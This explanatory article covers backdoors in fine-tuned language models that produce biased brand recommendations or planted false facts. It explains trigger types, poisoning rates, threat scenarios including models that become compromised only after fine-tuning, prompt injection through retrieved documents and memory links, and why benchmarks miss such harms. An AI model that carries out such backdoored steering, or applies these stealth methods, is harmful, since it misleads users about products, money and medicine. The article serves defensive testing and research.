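# Backdoors that make fine-tuned language models give biased recommendations or false facts, and how the harm is measured

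## What a backdoor in a fine-tuned model is

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model shows the target behaviour, which the attacker chose, such as naming a certain brand, slanting a verdict on a politician, or stating a falsehood as fact. Otherwise, it answers much as any comparable model would. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, part of the software-security foundation OWASP's list of security risks for applications built on language models, warns that a backdoor is hard to test for because it may leave the model's behaviour unchanged until the trigger appears.

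The backdoor is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker inserts an instruction into the text the model reads when it is used. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) stress in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* that once the backdoor is in the weights, nobody has to alter the input, so ordinary users can trigger it by asking ordinary questions.

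### Fine-tuning and poisoned examples

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's weights on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. For an assistant, each example is usually a request paired with the answer the developer wants. Alpaca, the model that Yan and colleagues attacked, is Meta's Llama fine-tuned on about 52,000 such pairs.

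Some fine-tuning methods change every weight. Others use less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition. In LoRA, for instance, a layer with weight matrix W uses W + AB instead, and training changes only the thin matrices A and B. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors planted by both kinds of method and notes that attackers frequently target the fine-tuning stage.

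A poisoned example is a training pair that someone made to teach the model the backdoor. The request contains the trigger, and the answer shows the target behaviour. Poisoned examples don't have to look broken. All of those in Yan and colleagues' experiments were valid requests with valid answers.

It may seem odd that such pairs don't spoil the model's other answers. The reason lies in what training minimises, which is the total error over the whole set. Write (x, y) for a clean pair and (x̃, y*) for a poisoned one, and let L measure how far the model's output f is from the answer in the pair. The total is

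Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean pairs + Σ L(f(x̃), y*) over the poisoned pairs.

As long as the trigger tells the two kinds of request apart, both sums can be small at once, because the same weights can give normal answers to normal requests and the attacker's answer to triggered ones. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a paper on image classifiers that much of this research builds on, illustrates the idea with two networks side by side. One does the ordinary job, the other only looks for the trigger, and a final layer lets the second overrule the first. An attacker usually can't add a second network, because the user has fixed the model's architecture, so the training has to build the trigger detector into the existing weights. The two-network picture makes it plausible that a backdoor can exist, but it isn't evidence of how a large language model stores one.

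Yan and colleagues added 520 requests about Joe Biden, paired with negatively slanted answers, to Alpaca's training set. Of the resulting model's answers to 200 test requests about Biden, 44.5% were negative. When they trained another model on the same 520 requests with ordinary answers, only 0.5% were negative, so the slant came from the poisoned answers rather than from extra exposure to the topic. On 218 general requests, the poisoned model scored 5.0 out of 10 with GPT-4 as the grader, compared with 5.1 for the original Alpaca.

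### The definition in symbols

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, state the definition compactly. Let f′ be the model with the backdoor, x an ordinary input and y the ordinary answer to it. Let x̃ be an input that contains the trigger, and y* the answer the attacker chose. Then

f′(x) ≈ y and f′(x̃) → y*.

Researchers test a backdoored model with and without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour. Clean utility is the quality of the model's answers when no trigger is present.

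An attacker wants both ASR and clean utility to be high. Papers report ASR in the same form, as successes divided by triggered prompts, although they differ on what counts as a success. Clean utility has no common scale. Li and colleagues use the average grade, from 1 to 10, that GPT-4 gives a model's answers to a set of open-ended questions. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses the score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. A reader can use either measure to compare a poisoned model with its own clean counterpart, but cannot compare a 7.1 from one paper with a percentage from the other.

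When the output is free text, y* is rarely one particular answer. Yan and colleagues therefore define the target through an instruction that the user never typed, which many different texts can satisfy. The attacker picks a set of requests (say, everything that involves discussing Joe Biden) and a hidden instruction p (describe him negatively). The model answers requests in the set as if p were added to the end, and answers all other requests as written.

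### Fixed strings and topics as triggers

A fixed-string trigger is a particular word, token or phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) use one with a harmless effect in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. After the trigger, a model that was writing in English switches to German.

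A semantic trigger is a topic or a meaning rather than a specific word. Yan and colleagues discuss a harmless and even useful example, in which a model responds to any reasoning problem, however it is worded, as if the user had added "Let's think step by step", a phrase known to improve answers.

The main difference in judging the danger is who sets off the trigger. Researchers often use the string "cf" because people rarely type it by accident, so the backdoor stays inactive until someone puts that string into the input. With a semantic trigger, everyone who raises the topic activates the backdoor without knowing it.

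Researchers use the terms for backdoors inconsistently. Das and colleagues distinguish syntactically from semantically triggered backdoors, but by "syntactically" they mean by specific tokens, which has little to do with grammar. Yan and colleagues say in a footnote that their attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning", and that they use "backdoor" loosely because the attack involves a trigger scenario. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) divides triggers more finely, into characters, words, sentences, sentence structure, meaning and style, and also lists punctuation and multi-turn conversations. Its example of a style trigger is an exam question rewritten in mock-Elizabethan English, which is neither a fixed string nor a topic.

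Some triggers are hard to classify as either a fixed phrase or a meaning. Li and colleagues use the phrase "fast food" as a trigger and call it semantic because it occurs naturally in users' questions. But all of their triggered test prompts contain the phrase, so it is unknown whether the backdoor would also fire when someone asks a similar question without it, such as where to get a quick burger. Finding out would require test prompts that avoid the phrase.

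### Counting the poison

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples as a share of the training set, though not all papers compute it this way. Yan and colleagues do, and they replace clean pairs with poisoned ones, so the total stays at about 52,000 and 52 poisoned pairs make 0.1%. That was enough to raise the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. Li and colleagues instead add poisoned pairs to 1,000 clean ones and divide by the number of clean pairs. Their "10%" is 100 poisoned pairs in a set of 1,100, or about 9.1%, and their "20%" is about 16.7%. The difference between the two methods is small at low rates but grows quickly. When the attacker builds the model, as Das and colleagues assume, the attacker can make the rate as high as they like.

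The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, varying the number of poisoned examples separately. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In pre-training, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

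It is less certain how far this carries over to slanted recommendations and false facts. The backdoors in these experiments made a model switch language, produce gibberish or comply with harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. The other studies can't resolve this, because Li and colleagues held the clean data at 1,000 pairs and Yan and colleagues held the total fixed. In both cases the number and proportion of poisoned examples rose together, so their effects can't be separated. A report on a poisoned model should therefore give both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set, so that readers can calculate the rate.

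### Biased recommendations and planted false claims

The two harms that matter most here are biased recommendations and false facts, and Li and colleagues illustrate both with McDonald's. In the first, the model recommends McDonald's whenever "fast food" comes up, regardless of what the user wanted. In the second, the model says McDonald's is a famous AI company when someone asks a general question about AI companies.

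The two outputs are wrong in different ways. McDonald's is a reasonable answer to a question about fast food, and a model that nobody has tampered with will often give it, so a single recommendation isn't evidence of a backdoor. The harm is in how much more often the model names McDonald's than it otherwise would. The claim about the AI company is false even if the model makes it only once.

A recommendation also isn't quite the same as a favourable opinion. In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that both kinds of trigger could turn a model against a topic but had limited success in making it more positive. This doesn't show that promotion is a minor worry, because failing to make a model write more warmly about a subject is weak evidence that an attacker would also fail to make it name a particular product.

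Li and colleagues call their second attack "hallucination injection". The name is a bit misleading, because a hallucination is ordinarily an error that a model makes by itself when it fills a gap with something plausible. In this attack, the attacker chooses the false claim in advance, and the claim recurs across many prompts and runs when the trigger is present.

To tell a backdoor from ordinary hallucination, a tester can check whether the false claim depends on the trigger. Hallucination is a poor explanation if the claim appears only when the trigger is present, and if the same base model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples does not make the claim on the same prompts. Repetition is the weakest sign of a backdoor, because a model can also repeat an ordinary error consistently, for instance when a popular misconception runs through its training text. The attacker's choice of falsehood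 is also hard to use as evidence because it doesn't show in the output. Researchers know which falsehood was chosen only because they planted it themselves.

### From wrong labels to steered text

The earliest of this work concerned pictures. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits that went wrong when a small mark appeared in the corner of the image, and then a classifier of street signs that read a stop sign as a speed limit when it bore a sticker. On clean images the sign classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. (Zhou and colleagues' survey credits this paper with rare-word triggers such as "cf". Those belong to later work on text.)

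Researchers applied the idea to text classifiers almost unchanged. For example, a backdoored classifier labels a positive film review negative when "cf" is placed in front of it. Scoring such an attack takes no judgement, because it only requires checking whether the label changed. The first backdoors in models that write text were also easy to score, because they made the model include a fixed sequence of words in its output.

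A backdoored classifier has to give a wrong label to serve the attacker, since only one label is right. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) departed from this by targeting tasks such as summarising, where one input has many acceptable outputs and an attacker can make the model favour those that suit him. The paper's summarising model wrote normal summaries unless an article mentioned a chosen name, in which case it wrote positive ones that still fitted the article. A slanted summary can therefore still be accurate by the standard measures. Yan and colleagues applied the same idea to models that follow instructions, where the slant can affect answers to any question on a topic, and Li and colleagues extended it to brand recommendations and invented facts.

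Free text is a harder target. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the range of possible answers is much wider, which makes the link between trigger and target harder to learn. Free text is also harder to score. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replace the single wrong answer with a yes-or-no test on the output, such as whether a summary is positive, and note that running the test takes another model, in their case a sentiment classifier. Most later studies use a second language model to score the answers. People can't easily do this scoring instead. Yan and colleagues read their poisoned model's answers themselves and found the bias hard to spot without checking other sources.

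## Stating the threat scenario

A slanted answer rarely looks wrong by itself, so a tester has to decide beforehand what to look for. "Someone could make the assistant favour a company" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which model to examine, what to ask it, which answers to count or what to compare them with. A usable threat scenario has six entries, each specifying part of the test.

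| Entry | What it fixes in the test |
|---|---|
| Who plants the backdoor | Which models to suspect, and whether the tester can get a clean model for comparison |
| What they can change | How many poisoned examples to assume, and whether to suspect only the data or the whole training process |
| What sets it off | The test prompts, with and without the trigger |
| What the model then does | Which answers count as successes |
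| Who is exposed | Whose questions the test prompts should resemble |
| Who gains | Which brand or claim to look for |

The clean model is the same base model, fine-tuned in the same way but without the poisoned examples.

Research papers often fill in the first four entries and neglect the other two. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives its attacker two main goals, which amount to high clean utility and a high attack success rate. These are conditions for the attack to work, but they don't explain why anyone would carry it out. A tester needs the motive to narrow the many possible biases to the few that someone would pay for.

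### Poisoned data in an honest developer's training set

Das and colleagues point out that most research on backdoors assumes the attacker can only slip poisoned examples into an unsuspecting developer's data. The developer chooses the base model, the training method and all the other data. The attacker can use only a few examples, because a large number would attract attention.

How the examples get in depends on the developer's data sources. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate them, though they add that researchers have studied this less than the poisoning of public web text. For the web, they cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

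The "what they can change" entry also needs a number. One candidate is Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents, though it comes from pre-training and covers only one behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a fixed trigger string. To score the attack, they had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how improbable the tokens are on average. They counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training for every size of model. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

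Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it shows even in a model that has not been fine-tuned. A biased recommendation is probably harder to teach, because the model has to recognise a subject in many wordings and then write a fluent answer that names the right brand. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. The experiments also did not show that such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues took a model with a language-switching backdoor and continued training it on clean text alone, the attack success rate slowly fell.

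Anthropic argues that attackers struggle more to get any text they control into a training set than to supply enough documents, and that someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples can already put text into the training set, which makes the contractor a more worrying attacker for a fine-tuned model than an anonymous author of web pages.

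Experiments on slanted answers give more relevant figures than 250. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues (2023) in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make T5, an older text model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Yan and colleagues slanted answers about Joe Biden with only 52 pairs. These are fine-tuning pairs, which are usually much shorter than the poisoned pre-training documents (1,680 tokens on average), so the counts aren't directly comparable. None of these experiments found the smallest number that would produce a brand recommendation or a planted false claim. A scenario should therefore give a range, perhaps from 50 to a few hundred pairs, and the tester should try several values within it.

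### Dishonest publishers and fine-tuning services

Das and colleagues study an attacker who builds a model and distributes it through a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, where users can learn little about its training. Because the attacker builds the model, they can poison any share of the training data. A scenario about a dishonest publisher that assumes a poisoning rate of 0.1% therefore understates what the attacker can do.

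Fine-tuning a model to give false answers also takes little computing power. Guo, Tang and Huang (2025), in *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, fine-tuned three open models on a set of harmful answers, including falsified history, and found that the models reproduced almost all of them. The fine-tuning took an hour on one consumer graphics card. However, they report no trigger for these models and no check that the models behaved normally on other questions. The experiment therefore shows that altering a model's answers is easy, but not that someone could hide the alteration.

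Guo and colleagues also list five groups of victims: the people who use the model, the companies that run model services, the owners of the original open models, the platforms that host models, and the platforms that resell access to them. The "who is exposed" entry should include only the people who read the answers, because a test of the model's output can't measure the money or reputation the others may lose.

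A commercial fine-tuning service has similar powers and knows more about its target. Huang and colleagues describe an untrustworthy provider who supplies a model tailored to the data and prompt formats that prospective customers use. The provider can pick a trigger that suits the customer's business, such as a question that every visitor to a travel site asks. But a customer who handed over their own training data can fine-tune the original base model on the same data elsewhere and use the result as the clean model. Someone who downloaded a finished model may have to settle for a less exact control, because the publisher may never have released the data.

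A customer of a fine-tuning service can also be the attacker. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so a firm could do the same to a chatbot it offers to the public without access to the model's weights. Users could not learn anything about the fine-tuning from the well-known name of the underlying model.

### A base model that changes after the user's own fine-tuning

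A user can download a base model, test it, find nothing wrong, fine-tune it on their own trusted data and still end up with a backdoored model. In *Watch Your Steps*, an ETH Zurich study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) show how an attacker can publish a base model that behaves normally until somebody fine-tunes it. The attacker never sees the user's data and doesn't need to know the fine-tuning settings.

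To build such a model, the attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning on general-purpose data during training. The attacker adjusts the published weights, θ, so that the model stays close to a normal one before fine-tuning but shows the unwanted behaviour with the fine-tuned weights, ft(θ). A tester can therefore find no problem with the published model even though the fine-tuned model is compromised.

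In the advertising experiment, the unwanted behaviour was putting the word "McDonald" into answers. The researchers added a backdoor to two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2. They then fine-tuned each one, along with clean versions of both, for 2,000 steps on four ordinary datasets, as a user might. The table gives the percentage of answers to 1,500 general prompts that contained the word.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics | After medical questions |
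|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, compromised | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 27.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, clean | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-2, compromised | 0.3 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 65.3 | 43.8 |
| Phi-2, clean | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The clean models went through the same fine-tuning and almost never produced the word, so it can't have come from the users' datasets.

Fine-tuning on general instructions did not activate the behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that this kind of data directly counteracts it. Their further tests suggest another possible reason, which is that the attacker had simulated fine-tuning on the same dataset. The attack was weakest whenever the user's dataset matched the attacker's. Either way, a user can't conclude from one harmless fine-tuning run that the base model is safe.

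The result also depends heavily on how the user trains. The researchers varied the settings on Llama-3.2-1B and repeated each run five times. In the standard set-up, which changes every weight, the word appeared in 43.6% of answers after training on medical data, 26.1% after mathematics and 12.7% after programming. With LoRA, the figures dropped to 8.8%, 3.6% and 0.2%. Cutting the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to a fifth gave 4.8%, 4.0% and 0.3%, and doubling it brought all three below 2.5%. But the word still appeared in between 8% and 31% of answers after 10,000 steps.

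Gloaguen and colleagues call this strong robustness, which seems generous because many users would end up with a model that hardly advertises. Their better argument is that an attacker who publishes a popular model doesn't need the attack to work for every user's model. The method also takes a lot of computing power, and they tried it only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, so its effect on larger ones is unknown.

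In this scenario, the attacker can change anything in the base model but can't control what happens to it afterwards. The people exposed are those who use the fine-tuned version. The advertising model in the table isn't strictly backdoored, because after fine-tuning it inserts the word without needing a trigger in the prompt. But Gloaguen and colleagues also built a version in which the word depends on a keyword in the prompt, which makes it a backdoor that lies dormant until fine-tuning.

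For this route, the tester has to examine the model after fine-tuning and compare it with a trusted copy of the same base model fine-tuned on the same data. The tests should cover more than the task the user cares about, because a user who trains a model on mathematics and checks only its mathematics could easily miss the advertisements. An early check is worthwhile because the behaviour emerged after a few hundred steps.

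### Who sets off the trigger

The person who types a prompt is usually the one who reads the answer, so an attacker who types a secret string to get a recommendation for their own product misleads no one else. A secret string makes more sense when the attacker wants to use the output themselves. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, for example, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

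To spread biased recommendations or false facts with a fixed-string trigger, an attacker has to get the string into other people's conversations. Anthropic mentions placing it on a website so that a model reads it when retrieving the page. A seller might also put it in the title of a product that a shopping assistant has to rank. If the threat scenario depends on a step like this, its description should include that step. The tester should then put the string where the model would encounter it in practice, because pasting it into the user's question measures something else.

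Semantic triggers need no such step. The attacker can't control who sets them off or when, but this is an advantage if the goal is to reach the public.

Huang and colleagues instead used a trigger made of ordinary words in separate parts of the prompt, such as one in the instruction and one in the text it applies to. The backdoor is meant to activate only when all of these words are present, partly so that normal users are unlikely to set it off by accident. In a test where LLaMA-7B had to name the emotion in a message, the attack success rate was 100%, and the rate of false activations stayed below 2.06%. This design would suit an attacker who wants to be the only one using the backdoor, but it is a poor fit for advertising, where the attacker wants strangers to activate it.

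The scenario should also list near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested their models with strings similar to the real trigger and reported how often the models still behaved normally. When the trigger is a topic, the near misses are related topics. If the trigger is "which earbuds should I buy?", a tester might ask how to clean earbuds or which loudspeakers to buy. Without such prompts, it is hard to distinguish a backdoor for earbuds from a general preference for one manufacturer.

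A trigger can single out a group of people without mentioning them. Suppose a model gives a false answer about a medicine only when the question is in Polish. Anyone who asked about the medicine in Polish would set off the backdoor, and a developer who tested only in English would never see it. A regional spelling, the name of a local bank or a question about one country's visa rules could work in a similar way. The match is never exact, since some Polish speakers ask in English and some people who write in Polish live elsewhere. In Souly and colleagues' language experiments, a string triggered output in German, so they don't show whether a language works as a trigger.

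A test for a trigger of this kind needs to compare the suspect model with a clean model on the same Polish questions. Comparing the suspect model's Polish answers with its English ones isn't enough, because a clean model may also answer less accurately in Polish if it has learned from less Polish text.

### Attacks through retrieved text and memory

Someone can slant a model's recommendations without changing its weights, and a user may not be able to tell from the answer whether the weights were changed. The "what they can change" entry has to separate these two cases because they call for different tests and repairs.

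Guo and colleagues describe a reseller that secretly adds instructions and promotional material to users' questions before passing them to a model such as Gemini. They got Gemini 2.5 to give their planted answers this way. They also found that instructing the model to ignore such additions could defend against the attack, but they say this can't defend against altered weights. When the weights are altered, the input contains no suspicious passage for the model to ignore.

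Text that a model retrieves can also bias its recommendations, though not always in the direction the attacker wants. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave several models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four of the documents were about the target brand, Edifier, and Paeng hid an instruction to promote the brand in one of those four. GPT-4o-mini then put the target product in its top two in 40% of trials, up from 17%. The rate fell from 54% to 8% in Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It hardly changed in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

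In a stronger version, Paeng lengthened the altered document and added other persuasive devices. Claude Opus then never placed Edifier in its top two in 50 trials. When Paeng replaced that document with one about another brand, the rate was 28%, so including the altered document hurt Edifier more than leaving it out. Paeng links this to Claude's safety training, which is plausible, but models from two companies differ in many ways, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of safety training.

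The reversal complicates the "who gains" entry, because the brand an attack appears to promote may not be the one behind it. A competitor could hide a clumsy promotion in a document about a rival and benefit when the model marks the rival down. Paeng's experiment also shows that attacks through text are easier to investigate, because the tester can remove the document and run the question again. A backdoor in the weights remains even when every retrieved document is clean.

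### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The best evidence that companies would want to bias assistants' recommendations comes from attempts to manipulate assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence an assistant for promotional purposes. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than scammers, and one was a security vendor.

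The prompts were in links that looked helpful, such as buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking such a button opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant follows that instruction, it stores this in the memory where it keeps facts about the user between conversations, and it may favour the company in later answers. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a "growth hack".

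This is good evidence of a commercial motive, but it covers only attempts. Microsoft gives no success rate and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Many of the prompts also asked the assistant to cite the company's website in future, which is a milder request than recommending a product.

Website buttons that plant memories in a user's assistant are weaker evidence that the same companies would poison a model's training data. Adding a button costs almost nothing and can pass for aggressive marketing. Poisoning requires access to a training set or a model, and would be harder to explain if discovered. It would also affect everyone who uses the model and raises the trigger topic, and they could not remove the backdoor themselves. A planted memory affects one user, who has to click the link first and can later delete the entry in the assistant's settings.

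Guo and colleagues write that they discovered this kind of attack when they saw underground sellers distributing models altered to send traffic to gambling websites. The claim would be directly relevant to trained-in backdoors, but they identify no seller, model or website. The source they cite is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin describe their own demonstration, where they hid an altered model on Hugging Face to spread fake news. It had nothing to do with gambling. Guo and colleagues' claim may be true, but their paper doesn't establish it.

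None of the works discussed here documents a confirmed case, outside research, of someone training a commercial or factual backdoor into a language model. This is little evidence of how common such backdoors are, because Microsoft searched links, which could not have revealed altered weights, and the academic studies tested models that the researchers had compromised themselves. For now, the case for testing is that the method has been demonstrated and the motive is plausible, and a threat scenario shouldn't claim more than that.

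### Two completed scenarios

The scenarios below are invented, one for each harm. In the first, a contractor poisons an honest developer's data. The limit of 100 pairs is an assumption based on the experiments with slanted opinions, and a tester should vary it. In the second, a publisher controls the whole model and uses a trigger that combines a language with a topic.

| Entry | Biased recommendation | Planted false claim |
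|---|---|---|
| Who plants the backdoor | A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples for an online shop's assistant | The publisher of a free financial assistant on a model-sharing platform |
| What they can change | Up to 100 of 50,000 training pairs, or 0.2%, but not the base model or the training method | All the weights and training data, but nothing after users download the model |
| What sets it off | Any request for advice on buying wireless earbuds. Near misses: cleaning earbuds, buying loudspeakers | A question in Portuguese about whether savings with firm B are safe. Near misses: the same question in English, questions in Portuguese about other firms |
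| What the model then does | It recommends brand A first, whatever the customer has asked for | It asserts that the state's deposit guarantee covers accounts with firm B, which is false |
| Who is exposed | Customers who ask the shop's assistant which earbuds to buy | Portuguese speakers who use the model, or a service built on it, to ask about firm B |
| Who gains | The maker of brand A, which pays the contractor, at the expense of rival makers | Firm B, which attracts deposits from people who think their money has a guarantee |

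Tests could show either scenario to be wrong. If the first is correct, the shop's assistant will recommend brand A more often than the clean model does when customers ask about buying earbuds, but about as often as the clean model when they ask for loudspeakers. If the second is correct, the financial assistant will state the false guarantee when asked about firm B in Portuguese but not in English, and a clean model will state it in neither language.

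## Why accuracy tests do not show these harms

Someone who suspects the shop's assistant or the financial assistant might start with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and compare the assistant's score with the original model's. The score is an average over all the questions, so it works well for detecting a model that has become worse at everything. But a backdoor changes only the answers to triggered prompts, and most benchmarks contain few or none of these.

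### Availability and integrity attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, groups attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to stop other people from using the system reliably. In an integrity attack, the attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce output that serves the attacker.

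Poisoned training data can reduce a model's availability or violate its integrity. In an early availability attack, Nelson and colleagues (2008) put long runs of words from legitimate email into spam messages. A filter trained on those messages blocked more legitimate mail, which made it less useful to everyone. Vassilev and colleagues write that this kind of poisoning typically degrades a model on all inputs, and that developers can usually detect it by monitoring ordinary measures such as accuracy. Targeted and backdoor poisoning instead violate integrity on a small set of inputs.

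Biased recommendations and planted false claims are integrity attacks. The maker of brand A gains nothing from a shopping assistant that gives bad answers in general, because customers would stop using the assistant.

NIST's terms don't quite match the ones used here. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues give a phrase that unlocks forbidden answers as an example of a backdoor, and they use "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change the answers to particular queries. The earbuds scenario would probably count as targeted poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe such attacks as notoriously hard to defend against, and cite a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that no defence can fully work when the attack covers a whole subpopulation of inputs. That work concerned classifiers, but a semantic trigger picks out something close to a subpopulation of inputs.

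A trigger is enough to hide any kind of harm from an average score, so the division between availability and integrity doesn't settle which harms a test will miss. OWASP classes data poisoning as an integrity attack but lists degraded performance among its common risks. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted makes the output useless, which is an availability harm, yet a test without the trigger string would miss it completely.

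### How the average dilutes the harm

Suppose that 0.5% of queries contain the trigger and that the model gets 95% of those wrong. Let q be the share of queries with the trigger, a the error rate on them, and e the clean model's error rate on the same queries. The backdoor raises the average error by

q(a − e) ≤ 0.005 × 0.95 = 0.00475,

or at most 0.475 percentage points. If the clean model already gets 20% of those queries wrong, the rise is only 0.375 points.

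A benchmark score has a margin of error because the questions are a sample of all those that someone could have asked. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 questions and 70% accuracy, that is

√(0.7 × 0.3/1000) ≈ 0.0145,

or about 1.4 points. The backdoor moves the average by a third of this at most.

If the suspect model and a clean one answer different sets of questions, comparing them makes the problem slightly worse because both scores have a margin of error. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points. A tester would need roughly 146,000 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.475 points at the usual 5% significance level.

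Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question lowers both scores. If the models differed only on triggered questions, the standard error of the difference would drop to about 0.2 points, and the gap might be detectable. But two separately fine-tuned models will also differ on other questions by chance. If exactly one model is right on 5% of the untriggered questions, and each model is right on half of those, the standard error rises back to about 0.7 points.

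This assumes that the trigger is as common in the benchmark as in real use. A standard exam in mathematics or medicine contains no requests for advice on earbuds, so q is zero and the backdoor does not change the expected score, however many questions of the same kind are added.

The tester could instead read a random sample of real queries and answers. Each one has a 0.00475 chance of showing the target behaviour, so the chance of at least one case in n queries is

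1 − (1 − 0.00475)ⁿ.

If one query in 200 contains the trigger, a tester who doesn't know the trigger needs about 630 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoored behavior at least once. If one query in 10,000 contains it, the tester needs about 31,500. A tester who knows the trigger has a 95% chance with a single prompt that contains it.

Even then, 630 is only the number needed for the sample to include a case, and the tester may not recognise it. At these rates, a service that answers a million queries a day would produce about 4,750 triggered answers.

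### Answers with nothing to mark wrong

The calculation above counts every successful triggered answer as an error, but an accuracy test would often mark such answers correct. Suppose three brands of earbuds are all reasonable choices. A clean model recommends each to about a third of customers, and a backdoored model recommends brand A to 95% of them. A grader who accepts any of the three brands gives both models full marks. To detect the bias, the tester has to count how often each model recommends each brand.

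Accuracy also doesn't show whether wrong answers favour one company. Two financial assistants might each make mistakes about deposit guarantees in 5% of their answers. The first sometimes says that a protected account has no cover and sometimes the reverse, while the second's mistakes all favour firm B. Both have the same accuracy, but only the second steers savings towards one company.

A normal recommendation rate can also be hard to determine. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on summaries of 1,000 hospital patients' notes, paired with answers that discouraged Covid-19 vaccination, suggested a harmful drug combination or ordered unnecessary scans. They then tested the models on 200 other patients. GPT-4o recommended the vaccine to 99.5% of patients after fine-tuning on clean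 answers and to 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. The medical task itself triggered the slanted answers, without any secret word in the prompts.

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every patient, while Llama-2 70B recommended it to only 8%. The poisoned model recommended it to 20.4%. A tester who knew only that figure could not tell it was abnormal by comparing it with other companies' models, because the untampered Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine even less often. The change is obvious only when the poisoned model is compared with the clean one.

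Reading individual answers does little to reveal the bias, because the models give plausible medical reasons for what they recommend. Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from poisoned ones and reported an accuracy below 1%. That figure is hard to interpret, since guessing between two equally common options would be right half the time, but it is no evidence that a model judge can detect the bias unaided.

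### Medical falsehoods that benchmarks missed

Accuracy tests can miss planted false claims, even though a grader can mark these wrong, unlike recommendations. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular dataset for training language models, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The abstract reports that the resulting models were more likely to propagate medical errors, yet matched uncorrupted models on the open benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models.

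TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information even at this level of poisoning. It doesn't give the rate for a clean model, so we can't tell how many of these errors the poisoning caused. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the study's co-author Eric Oermann works, writes that the team put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. This seems to be a mistake, because the abstract describes a simulated attack on a dataset, and the researchers treat LLaMA 2 as a hypothetical target in a passage that TechSpot quotes.

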